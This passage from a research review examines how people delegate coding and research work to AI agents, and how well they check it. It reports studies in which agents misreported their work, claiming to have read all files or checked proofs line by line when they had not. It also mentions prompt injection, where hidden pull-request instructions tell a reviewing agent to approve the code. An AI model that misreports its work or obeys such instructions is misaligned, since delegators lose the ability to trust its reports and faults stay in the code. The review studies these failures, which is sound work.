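Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% had misleading reports, which either didn't disclose the gaps or made a false claim. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs, reported that it had read all of them in full, and missed all three planted errors. Other reports misled without a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but it had never looked at the contents of 85 of them.

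Smyth and colleagues report that reviews with a false claim of completeness missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of reviews that opened every file. The comparison pools jobs of different difficulty, so the false claim may not account for all of the difference. Reviews that admitted skipping work missed the most. But a delegator who reads that an agent skipped 113 proofs knows that someone still has to check them, while one who reads that it checked all 240 has no reason to look again. The misleading reports left 993 planted defects unmentioned, 29% of all the opportunities to find one.

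Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines that establish it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. They reported about half of the planted defects overall, which implies that roughly four fifths of the misses came from not reading all the evidence and one fifth from reading it but not reporting the defect.

Some agents in the second group seem to have seen what they expected. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model only a proof with a faulty step. In some runs it approved the proof, restated the step correctly without noting the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and did not verify the one it was given, though they call this an interpretation. A developer who skims the password reset and expects an expiry time could make the same mistake.

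The researchers designed the jobs to make thorough review hard, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and are weak evidence of how often agents mislead in general. The judge was at least consistent, giving the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete runs.

### Requiring the agent to use helpers

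Smyth and colleagues also tested delegation between agents. They ran six of the models again, 600 times with an instruction to hand substantive parts of the review to subagents (helper agents that the lead agent starts) and 600 times with an instruction not to.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
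| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews that left files unopened | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, out of those reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, out of all reviews | 46% | 31% |

Every model found more defects with subagents, and Claude Opus 5 went from 69.7% to 95.7%. The last row, calculated from the two above it, shows fewer misleading reports with subagents, and it is the more useful row for someone deciding whether to require them. The paper instead stresses the fifth row, which suggests that delegation makes reports less honest. But the two percentages in that row describe different groups of reviews, because subagents finished many reviews that the lead agent would have left incomplete. However, hardly any of the reviews left incomplete with subagents came with a warning (12, compared with about 66 without subagents).

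When agents could choose whether to use subagents, they often didn't. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44, while Claude Opus 5 and the GPT models never did. Judged by the defects found, these lead agents delegated too little. The comparison leaves out cost, so it doesn't show whether this would still be true if the cost of the extra reading were counted.

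### How much a closer review catches

The subagent experiment is close to a trial of review depth, because the instruction the researchers assigned made the agents read more. The agents read 20 percentage points more of the lines and reported 20 points more of the defects.

The evidence about people is more limited. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 39% of the faults that automatic checks had missed. They chose how long to spend, so the result doesn't show how many more faults a person would catch if asked to spend ten more minutes.

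The results for agents suggest splitting the catch rate s from the formal models into two parts:

$$s\approx r\,d$$

Here r is the share of faults whose evidence the reviewer reads, and d is the chance of recognising a fault after reading its evidence. For the agents, r was about 0.6 and d was 0.83, so the catch rate, r × d, was about 0.5. More time mainly raises r. In the search formula from the formal models, the catch rate approaches 100% as the review gets longer, but when r and d are separated it can't rise above d. A reviewer who takes five minutes on average to reach a fault would catch 95% of faults in fifteen minutes under the original formula and 79% with d at 0.83. Past that point, a second reviewer or a different kind of check helps more than another hour of reading. A person's d could be higher or lower than an agent's.

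### Estimating the faults that nobody found

The number of faults found in delegated work depends on how many there are and how hard somebody looked. If a developer delegates two similar features to two agents, then reviews the first closely and the second quickly, the review may find more faults in the first even if both have the same number.

| | Faults present | Share caught | Faults found | Faults left |
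|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, close review | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Second agent, quick review | 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 |

The second agent made twice as many mistakes as the first and left eight times as many in the accepted code. Judged only by the faults found, however, it did better work and should be given the next feature. Any measure of delegation quality that counts known faults rewards people for not looking for them.

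If the catch rate is known, the true number of faults is about the number found divided by that rate. Six faults found at a rate of 39% suggest about 15 in total. But the catch rate in the programming experiment ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the fault, so the same six faults could suggest a total anywhere from 8 to 75. The correction needs a catch rate specific to the reviewer and the kind of work.

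Planting faults provides one. Someone adds P faults to the work before the review and removes them afterwards. If the reviewer finds p of the planted faults and n real ones, and real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the estimated number of real faults is

$$\hat N=n\,\frac{P}{p}$$

If the reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted faults and 9 real ones, there are about 15 real faults, and about 6 are still in the code. This estimate is rough because finding 6 of 10 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 31% to 83%, so the number of real faults could be between 11 and 29. If the same reviewer finds 60 of 100 planted faults over many reviews, the range narrows to between 13 and 18, not counting chance variation in how many real faults the reviewer finds.

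A second reviewer makes planting unnecessary. Two people review the same work without talking to each other. The first finds n<sub>1</sub> faults, the second finds n<sub>2</sub>, and m faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found m of the first reviewer's n<sub>1</sub> faults, and if they found the same share of all the faults, then

$$\frac{m}{n_1}=\frac{n_2}{N},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

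We can estimate the total number of faults, including those neither reviewer found, by multiplying the two reviewers' counts and dividing by the number of faults both found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the reviewers find 9 and 8 faults and 6 are the same, the estimate is 12. Together they have found 11, so about one is left. If only 3 are the same, the estimate is 24 and they have found 14, so about ten are left.

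Both methods underestimate the number of faults when some are much harder to find than others. Suppose a feature has 20 faults, and each reviewer catches 80% of the ten easy ones and 10% of the ten hard ones. Each reviewer finds 9 on average, and they share about 6.5, so the estimate is 12.5 and only one fault seems to be left. The actual number left is 8.5, nearly all of them hard. Planting ten easy faults gives an estimate of about 11. Planting equal numbers of easy and hard faults gives the right answer, 20, but only because the real faults have the same mix, which nobody knows in advance. Faults discovered after earlier work was accepted are a reasonable source of faults to plant, because they are by definition the kind that reviewers miss.

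In the overclaiming study, Smyth and colleagues kept only planted defects that a model reliably reported when it saw just the relevant files. That was sensible for their purpose, because a miss then reflects a failure of the review and not a defect the model couldn't recognise. But real collections also contain faults that a model would not recognise even when shown only the relevant files, so the agents' catch rate on real faults is probably lower than their 50% on planted ones.

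Reviewers must also be independent. Two runs of the same model are likely to overlook the same things, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. If a person focuses on security while an agent focuses on style, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. A developer who knows that somebody has planted faults will probably look harder than usual, so the measured catch rate may not apply to ordinary work.

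One small pull request rarely contains enough faults for either method to work. A team could instead plant a fault in every tenth pull request for a few months and record who catches it, how long they take and what kind of fault it is. This would give the team the catch rates by review depth that the formal models need. The team would also need a reliable way to remove any uncaught faults before merging.

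## Field records of division, review and rework

Nearly all teams keep records of their work, though few plant faults in it. GitHub, the most widely used code-hosting site, stores every pull request with its comments and later changes. Researchers have mined these histories, watched developers at work and interviewed them. The people studied all decided for themselves what to hand over and how closely to check it, so the records show real delegation decisions but rarely what would have happened if the person had decided otherwise.

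### Handing over a whole issue or one step at a time

Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 Microsoft developers work on 33 issues (bug reports and feature requests) in open-source projects to which they had already contributed. Each developer used Cursor's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for about an hour, and the researchers asked them to make only small changes by hand. An issue counted as resolved if the developer was satisfied enough with the code to submit it, sometimes after finishing tests or configuration. The developers resolved 16 of 29 issues (55%), excluding four that they dropped for outside reasons.

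Some developers gave the agent the whole issue and asked for a solution, and they resolved 38% of the issues they handled this way. Others split the issue into steps, moved on only when they were happy with the current step, and resolved 83%. Splitting took more effort, averaging 11 prompts per issue compared with 7.

This gap doesn't measure the effect of splitting, because the developers chose how to work. To split an issue, a developer has to know roughly what the steps are, and someone who knows that is more likely to succeed either way. But one experienced user said they handed over self-contained issues whole and gave more direction on issues that touched several parts of the code. If others did the same, the split issues were harder, and the gap understates the benefit of splitting. The two strategies also overlapped, since a developer whose first attempt at the whole issue failed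 might continue step by step.

Selection would have to be strong to explain the whole gap. If developers resolved 90% of the issues they already understood and 30% of the others, however they divided the work, they would have to understand 88% of the issues they split and only 13% of those they handed over whole to produce this gap. But the sample is small. The percentages and the 16 successes fit roughly 10 of 12 split issues and 6 of 16 others, so two more failures among the split issues would have lowered their rate from 83% to 67%. Kumar and colleagues ran no statistical tests and warn against generalising.

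Their other comparisons have the same problem. Developers resolved 79% of the issues for which they wrote some code themselves and 33% of the rest. Their own code may have helped, but developers may also finish the work by hand only when the agent's draft is nearly right.

The result seems to contradict the theory of Demirer and colleagues, which supports handing over a run of steps together, but that theory assumes the agent can simply try again after a failure. The developers in this study had to understand a large, faulty change before they could repair it, and their early-2025 agent often failed on whole issues. A more reliable agent would make handing over the whole issue more attractive.

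### Checking during the work and afterwards

The developers in these sessions followed the agent's steps live after 84% of their prompts, and they read the changed lines after 67% of the responses that changed code. They rejected only about 10% of the changes and usually asked for improvements. In 52% of their requests for code, they asked the agent to correct something it had already written.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used agents every day, and heard a different account. They rarely watched an agent work. Instead, they put their effort into writing standing instructions, agreeing on a plan, splitting the task into pieces they could test separately, and reviewing the result. They may watch less because their agents work on small pieces and finish quickly. Kumar and colleagues' participants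 were also mostly new to such agents, and a researcher was watching them.

The interviewed developers gave two main reasons why reviewing finished work is hard. They feel distant from code they did not write. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting, and another spent a long time changing a font size because they first had to understand the agent's code. They also feel they have to reread everything after each fix, because the agent may have changed other parts of the code.

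The earlier password reset example leaves out this repeated reading because the developer in it redoes faulty work by hand. The link code in that example takes 50 minutes to write and 25 minutes to review closely. If the developer asks the agent for two fixes and reads everything again each time, the review alone takes 75 minutes. Reading only the changed lines would be quicker, but the developer could miss a fix that breaks something elsewhere.

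Developers coped by taking shortcuts. They judged the work by the agent's plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. The Plan-Then-Execute experiment and METR's maintainer study showed that neither a good plan nor passing tests guarantee a good result. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and thinking it looked right. The review was complete by the share of output read, but the developer had little chance of recognising a subtle fault.

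Review depth also varied with the stakes. One developer approved every line of code that other teams depended on, while others let agents run almost unsupervised on prototypes. This fits the formal models, in which the best review time rises with the harm a missed fault would cause. We can't tell from the interviews whether these developers chose the right depth, because nobody timed the reviews or checked the code for remaining faults. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at the same company.

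### What happens before a merge

Pull requests cover far more people than interviews do, but in less detail. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examines 9,427 closed pull requests written by four agents on GitHub up to August 2025. Developers accepted 6,819 of them, and 1,501 of those (22%) had review comments. That count includes comments from automated reviewers, so the share with a human comment may be lower. Reviewers can also read code carefully and approve it without commenting, so some of the other 78% may have been read too.

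In about 93% of the accepted pull requests, the developer who gave the agent the task also merged the result. Acceptance therefore mostly reflects the delegator's opinion, whereas METR's maintainers graded changes without knowing who had written them.

Cynthia and colleagues compared core developers, who had written or reviewed the largest shares of their project's earlier pull requests, with occasional contributors:

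| | Core developers (390) | Occasional contributors (1,311) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests accepted | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Comments on a pull request, where there were any | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Accepted after a developer changed the code | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Accepted with all automatic checks passed | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Accepted without any automatic checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Core developers seem to check more closely, but they also delegate different work. Tests and documentation made up 42.7% of their accepted agent pull requests, while occasional contributors spread theirs evenly over bug fixes, features, documentation and tests. Some projects may have no automatic checks set up, in which case developers had to merge without them. The figures for changed code are also uncertain, because the results add up to 1,653 changed pull requests but the methods section gives 4,339, which would be 64%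 of those accepted.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that people merge agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, but that pull requests from four of the five agents studied draw more comments than human ones. Agents may be given narrower tasks, which could explain the faster merges. The extra comments may mean that reviewers paid closer attention, that the pull requests had more faults, or both.

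*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) follows 224 organisations that develop AI, starting in early 2024. It counts a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it. Pull requests with traces of AI typically had a lower review rate, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people with many unreviewed pull requests caused it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, and the comment rate for those without AI traces fell to the level of those with them. Reviewers may be paying less attention to all code, but agents may also have written some of the code that shows no trace of AI.

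### Churn and reverts after the merge

A merged change can still cause rework, which researchers usually measure by churn and revert rate. Churn is how much people change the code again soon after the merge, and the revert rate is the share of merged changes that people later undo.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, measured both for 37,623 pull requests, 33,596 from five agents and 4,027 from people. They date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they are weak evidence about the agents of 2026. The agents' pull requests come from the AIDev dataset, which contains 932,791 and is described by Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) in *AIDev*. Kraishan used the 3.6% from projects with more than 100 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks. The merge rate and the last column in the table are calculated from Kraishan's counts.

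| Author | Median lines changed | Merged | Reverted within 90 days, out of those merged | Merged and not reverted, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 83% | 6.1% | 78% |
| Devin | 61 | 54% | 14.5% | 46% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 43% | 12.5% | 38% |
| Cursor | 96 | 65% | 11.4% | 58% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 59% | 10.5% | 53% |
| People | 52 | 76% | 11.5% | 68% |

Maintainers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human changes, and Devin's somewhat more often than human ones. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ detectably from the human rate. Kraishan concludes that it matters more which agent wrote the code than whether an agent or a person did. The revert rate covers only merged changes, so it misses a problem shown in the last column. Merged Copilot changes were about as likely to last as human ones, but fewer than half of Copilot's pull requests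 were merged, and somebody had to read or at least dismiss the rest.

The revert rates are also an indirect measure. Kraishan searched for later commits (saved sets of changes) that touched the pull request's most-changed file and had a message that looked like a revert. This can count a commit that undid somebody else's change to the same file, and it misses cases where a developer rewrites the code without describing the change as a revert. The human pull requests came from 810 projects in which agents were also active, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests, or 29%, came from those projects. Kraishan's revert comparison uses all the agents' merged pull requests that could be followed, so it partly compares different projects.

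For churn, Kraishan divides the number of later commits to the most-changed file, F, by the number of lines the pull request changed, C:

$$c=100\,\frac{F}{C}$$

The median F, the number of later commits to a change's main file per 100 lines changed, is 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. Nearly all of this difference comes from dividing by size, because Claude Code's pull requests are almost ten times as long. At these medians, a typical Claude Code change of 495 lines has about 2.5 later commits to its main file, and a typical human change of 52 lines has about 2.8. Later commits also include new features and unrelated work, so F measures how active a file is as much as how much repair it needs.

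Neither measure shows how long repairs take. The records don't distinguish a revert that took a minute from one that followed a day of investigation.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Records from a single company can show how the same developers change over time. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

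The company reached its target in the tenth month. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use, reaching 1.5 times the original level under the strictest controls. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

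The added pull requests were larger and more often contained features and bug fixes, so splitting work into smaller pull requests doesn't explain the gain. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of it.

Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, but the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. A larger share of human reviews were approvals without comment. If the number of pull requests doubled over the same period, the number without human review would have risen nearly sixfold.

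Revert rates and later fixes stayed flat, which is consistent with three explanations. The human reviews that disappeared may have caught little, the AI reviewers may have caught the same faults, or more faults may now be undetected because fewer people read the code. AI's share of pull requests had risen to about 90% by the end of the period, and much of that code was only a few months old. Because the number of pull requests doubled, a flat revert rate still means about twice as many reverts.

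### Whether people still need to review code

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that quality control no longer requires human code review. He claims that agents can now find defects, enforce style and explain changes to colleagues at lower cost than people. In his view, requiring people to approve agents' code fails because reviewers accept code that looks right and can't review more as agents produce more. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a responsible person. The paper relies on earlier studies and presents no new data.

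The field records support much of his description of human review. At the company whose output doubled, reviewers became a bottleneck and increasingly approved without comment. Most accepted agent pull requests on GitHub had no comments.

The evidence doesn't establish that agents review better. Monperrus relies partly on agents' SWE-bench scores, which overstate how much of their work maintainers would accept, and the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested as reviewers missed about half the planted defects. Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the faults it tends to produce. He also warns that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request telling the reviewing agent to approve it, a problem without a complete solution. He proposes using several independent agent reviewers to reduce missed faults, which works only if they don't all miss the same ones.

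Whether a human review saves time after an agent's review depends partly on how many faults remain. Suppose the human review takes 15 minutes, 5% of changes still have a fault after the agent's review, and the person finds 39% of those faults, as in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The person then finds about two faults per hundred changes, so the review saves time only if finding a fault early saves more than 15/(0.05 × 0.39), or about 770 minutes. If only 1% of changes still have a fault, finding one early must save more than about 3,850 minutes, or 64 hours.

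On these numbers, Monperrus is right about a change to the wording on a page but wrong about a password reset that could let strangers into accounts. None of the field studies measured how many faults remain after an agent's review or how many of those a person finds, so his claim that the balance has already tipped for most changes is untested. He also considers only the quality of the current change. Developers who never read the code may become worse at deciding what to delegate, as the interviewed developers suggested when they described growing distant from it.

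### Unlabelled agents, easier tasks and closer reading

Comparisons between agents' and people's pull requests all depend on knowing who wrote what. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of agents in 128,018 GitHub projects, such as configuration files and commits that name an agent as co-author. By February 2026 they estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% of the projects had adopted agents. Users can switch off many of these traces. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the same team notes that older code-completion tools usually leave no traces and that the traces change quickly.

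Unlabelled agent work ends up in the human group and makes the two groups look more alike. If maintainers revert 12% of the changes humans wrote and 8% of those agents wrote, but agents wrote a quarter of the changes counted as human, the human rate appears to be 11% and the difference shrinks from four points to three.

People also choose which tasks to give to agents, and this can reverse a comparison of revert rates. Suppose maintainers revert agents' changes more often than people's for both documentation (5% against 4%) and new features (15% against 12%). If documentation makes up 80% of the agents' work and 30% of the people's, and new features make up the rest, the overall revert rates are 7.0% for agents and 9.6% for people, so the agents look better. Kraishan lists this problem among the study's limits. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with agents' help were larger than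 purely human ones and contained many features and fixes, so agents don't get only trivial work, though a large change isn't necessarily difficult.

Like counts of known faults, merge and revert rates depend on how carefully people look for faults before and after the merge. Two teams that each receive 100 pull requests, 20 of them faulty, can report different rates if one reviews closely and keeps reading its code later and the other does neither.

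| | Close readers | Quick readers |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty pull requests rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Pull requests merged | 84 | 96 |
| Faulty ones among those merged | 4 | 16 |
| Reverted within 90 days | 3 (3.6%) | 2 (2.1%) |
| Faulty ones left in the code | 1 | 14 |

The quick readers have a higher merge rate and a lower revert rate, although they leave 14 times as many faulty changes in their code. Light review could also explain part of Codex's good results. In Kraishan's data, Codex had the highest merge rate and the lowest revert rate of all the agents, but only 5.4% of its pull requests had review records, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. Easy tasks or good code would produce the same pattern, and the records aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

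A team could remove the effect of uneven reading by auditing a random one in twenty of its merged pull requests. An experienced maintainer would spend the same time on each without knowing who wrote it. If the audit finds 60% of the faults in both agents' and people's changes, both counts are too low by the same factor and the comparison is still fair. To test Monperrus's claim, the team could also randomly choose half of its routine changes to skip human review, then compare the audit findings for the two groups.

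## Research projects handed to agents

A maintainer can audit merged code because the team knows roughly what each change should do, but part of the work in research is finding out what to aim for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three kinds of task that employees take on as they gain experience: carrying out work someone else has specified, designing an approach to a given goal, and deciding which problems are worth working on. Automated tests suit the first kind far better than the other two.

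A researcher who sets out to show that a method works may find that it doesn't. They can then repair the method, ask a narrower question or drop the project, and any of these may be right, so whether the project met its original goal is a poor measure of its quality. No program can check many of the decisions along the way, such as whether a dataset is broad enough to support a conclusion or whether an idea deserves another week. A mistake in one of these decisions also spoils the work that follows, since correct code and careful statistics will not help if the data cannot answer the question.

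Even peer review, the usual way to judge finished research, is unreliable. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

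Researchers have got around this either by studying tasks with a known target, such as reproducing a published result, or by asking experts to judge an open question in depth.

### Reproducing a published result

Reproducing a result means running a study's own code on its own data and checking whether the same numbers come out. Somebody else has already chosen the question, the data and the analysis, so the remaining work is mostly engineering: installing the right software, finding the right script and repairing what no longer works. CORE-Bench is a benchmark of such tasks. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, the best agent solved all of them and the next four solved 97.4%.

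In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent helps a person reproduce published research. Five of them, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each person attempted ten papers in a random order, five with an agent and five without, and each paper had at least one attempt with an agent and one without. Each of the 50 sessions had a three-hour limit.

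The agent was Codex running GPT-5.4. It could run code without asking permission, but had instructions to stop and consult the person if it could not get past an obstacle after two or three attempts. People working without it could search the web but not use generative AI.

Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 sessions by hand hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. The ratio is based on the length of the whole session, so the saving in hands-on time could be larger, as with coding agents.

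In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the person only started the machine and the agent, which then did all the work. In three of the other six, the person made minor suggestions. In one, the agent made major errors and the person had to redirect it, and in another the person had to clarify the scope at the start. In the last, the agent spent a lot of time on a wrong approach, then stopped as instructed and proposed another, which worked once the person had approved it. Handing over the whole reproduction was therefore usually feasible, and the instruction to stop and ask helped at least once. Nobody repeated the six sessions without help, so some of that help may have been unnecessary.

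Nadgir and colleagues also compared how the agent and the people working by hand dealt with obstacles. On 39 occasions, both met the same type of obstacle in the same paper:

| Outcome | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Agent recovered better | 11 |
| Person recovered better | 6 |
| Both recovered equally well | 22 |

On four papers, the agent fully repaired missing or broken files that people could not. Overall, it left 2 of its 114 obstacles unresolved, while people left 11 of their 60. Some of the agent's extra obstacles came from its own surroundings. For example, it worked on a machine without a screen and sometimes mistook a slow installation for a frozen one. The comparison covers only runs the agent finished alone, which leaves out the sessions where it did worst.

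Measuring delegation precision and coverage requires knowing how a person and an agent each handled the same subtask, and these 39 cases are a rare record of that. Handing over all 39 obstacles would give a coverage of 100% but a precision of only 11/39, or 28%, because the 22 ties count against precision. Yet the agent halved the time, so handing them over was probably right.

The researchers wanted to learn about the process and did not check whether the final answers were correct, which is a large gap for judging delegation. An agent that quickly arrived at a wrong number would count as having saved time. The researchers deliberately included two papers that earlier replicators had not been able to reproduce perfectly, and they did not know beforehand which of the machine-learning papers would reproduce.

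In the benchmark runs, agents that found the cause of a problem in the original code and fixed it got the right answer 95.2% of the time. Those that abandoned the code and rewrote the analysis got it right 67.8% of the time. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where both happened, so task difficulty doesn't explain it. A person who sees only the final number can't tell which approach the agent took. The agents' stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across five set-ups, they passed 93% of their runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. A reviewer with ten minutes would do better to check whether the agent rewrote the code.

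### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions without a known answer, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review its output. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas, or characters, that language models can adopt, and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. The original authors wrote each question without hinting at promising approaches. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, further credit for experiments, a computer with full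 web access, and helper agents. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent program, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Unusual data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

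The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete, typeset papers. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

The agents first ran into trouble when they had to decide what the evidence showed. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore three methods. It tried the first, saw some encouraging results, dropped the other two and stopped after five hours. It later ran a comparison with a rival method on an equal training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim.

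The other agent considered six approaches and discarded all of them within fourteen hours, after small tests on artificial data. Suppose one of the six was right and a quick test had a 30% chance of showing it. The agent would discard the right idea 70% of the time, and careful work on the remaining ideas could not recover it. The agent had been asked for a detector, but instead of running better tests, it wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap". The set-up may have encouraged this, because the agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had failed.

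A helper agent reviewed each draft as a conference referee would, and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Its final reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they left more than half of their budget for running costs unspent. It remains unknown whether such AI reviews can recognise good research, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts on these two papers.

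To check whether the agent program explained the earlier result, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The agent spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to properly test the one it chose. It found and used a real dataset, whereas the other agent had relied mainly on artificial ones, but it made no novel contribution either.

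The test covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have influenced how they designed the test and read the logs. They have released the reviews and most of the records so that others can check. The scores are low enough that a somewhat kinder reviewer would probably still have rejected both papers. The cause of the failures is less certain, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree about it. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or an inability to let go of an early idea.

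### Scoring engineering apart from judgement

The conference's review form has no criterion for engineering. A delegator who saw only "1 of 6" would conclude that the agent was useless for this project, even though it had done engineering work that might take a person weeks. A checklist of completed steps would overstate the agent's success, as checklists for research replication can when they give credit for code that looks right but produces no confirmed result. Relying on either score alone would lead a delegator to make poor choices about what to hand over next time.

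Separate scores are more useful for deciding what to delegate. On this evidence, a researcher could hand over the literature search, the coding and the running of experiments, and perhaps ask the agent for a first list of hypotheses. The researcher should still choose the data, decide what result would settle the question, and decide when to abandon an approach. Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) judged engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The two shadow evaluations suggest dividing the work slightly differently, because the agents' initial ideas were reasonable but their later decisions about those ideas were not.

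People who rely on their expectations may misjudge which parts of a project to delegate. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the results. Nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, which did not happen. A researcher who acted on that forecast would have kept the engineering, the part of the project that the agent could do.

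A small invented project shows how much the separate scores matter. Designing a study takes a researcher 4 days, and the engineering takes 16. If an agent does the engineering, the researcher spends 2 days on instructions and review. If the agent also designs the study, the researcher spends 1 more day checking the result. The researcher's designs are sound 80% of the time and the agent's 20%. The engineering always works, whoever does it, but an unsound design makes the study worthless. As in GDPval's formula for repeated tries, dividing the days per attempt by the chance of success gives the days per sound study:

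| Plan | Researcher's days per attempt | Design is sound | Researcher's days per sound study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 20 | 80% | 25 |
| Researcher designs, agent does the engineering | 6 | 80% | 7.5 |
| Agent does everything | 3 | 20% | 15 |

Delegating everything takes the least time per attempt but twice as much time per sound study as the split plan. All three plans have the same engineering score, so only the design score distinguishes these two. If the agent's designs were sound 40% of the time, the two plans would take equal time per sound study.

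The last row rests on two assumptions that favour the agent. The first is that a new attempt has the same chance of success as the first, but a second model on the same question failed in much the same way. The second is that one day is enough to recognise an unsound design, but Kirgis and colleagues found that careful grading takes an expert days. If a researcher could not recognise unsound designs, most of the studies they accepted would be worthless.

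Engineering and judgement scores are not always easy to separate. Testing an idea on too little data, for example, could count as a fault in either. Other failures were obvious and easy to test for. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which the agents knew about and a program could have checked. In one run the agent also saved an access token, a kind of password, in the project's files, which an engineering score that counts only finished steps would not reflect.

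### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

AI companies have far more records of delegated research than any outside study. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) describes the next goal, set for March 2028, as a system that could choose its own research questions with less supervision. Reaching that goal would take research judgement beyond the engineering skill that the intern's tasks require.

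OpenAI also had another AI agent classify its researchers' sessions as successful or not, and grouped the sessions by the estimated time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. Over the last six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

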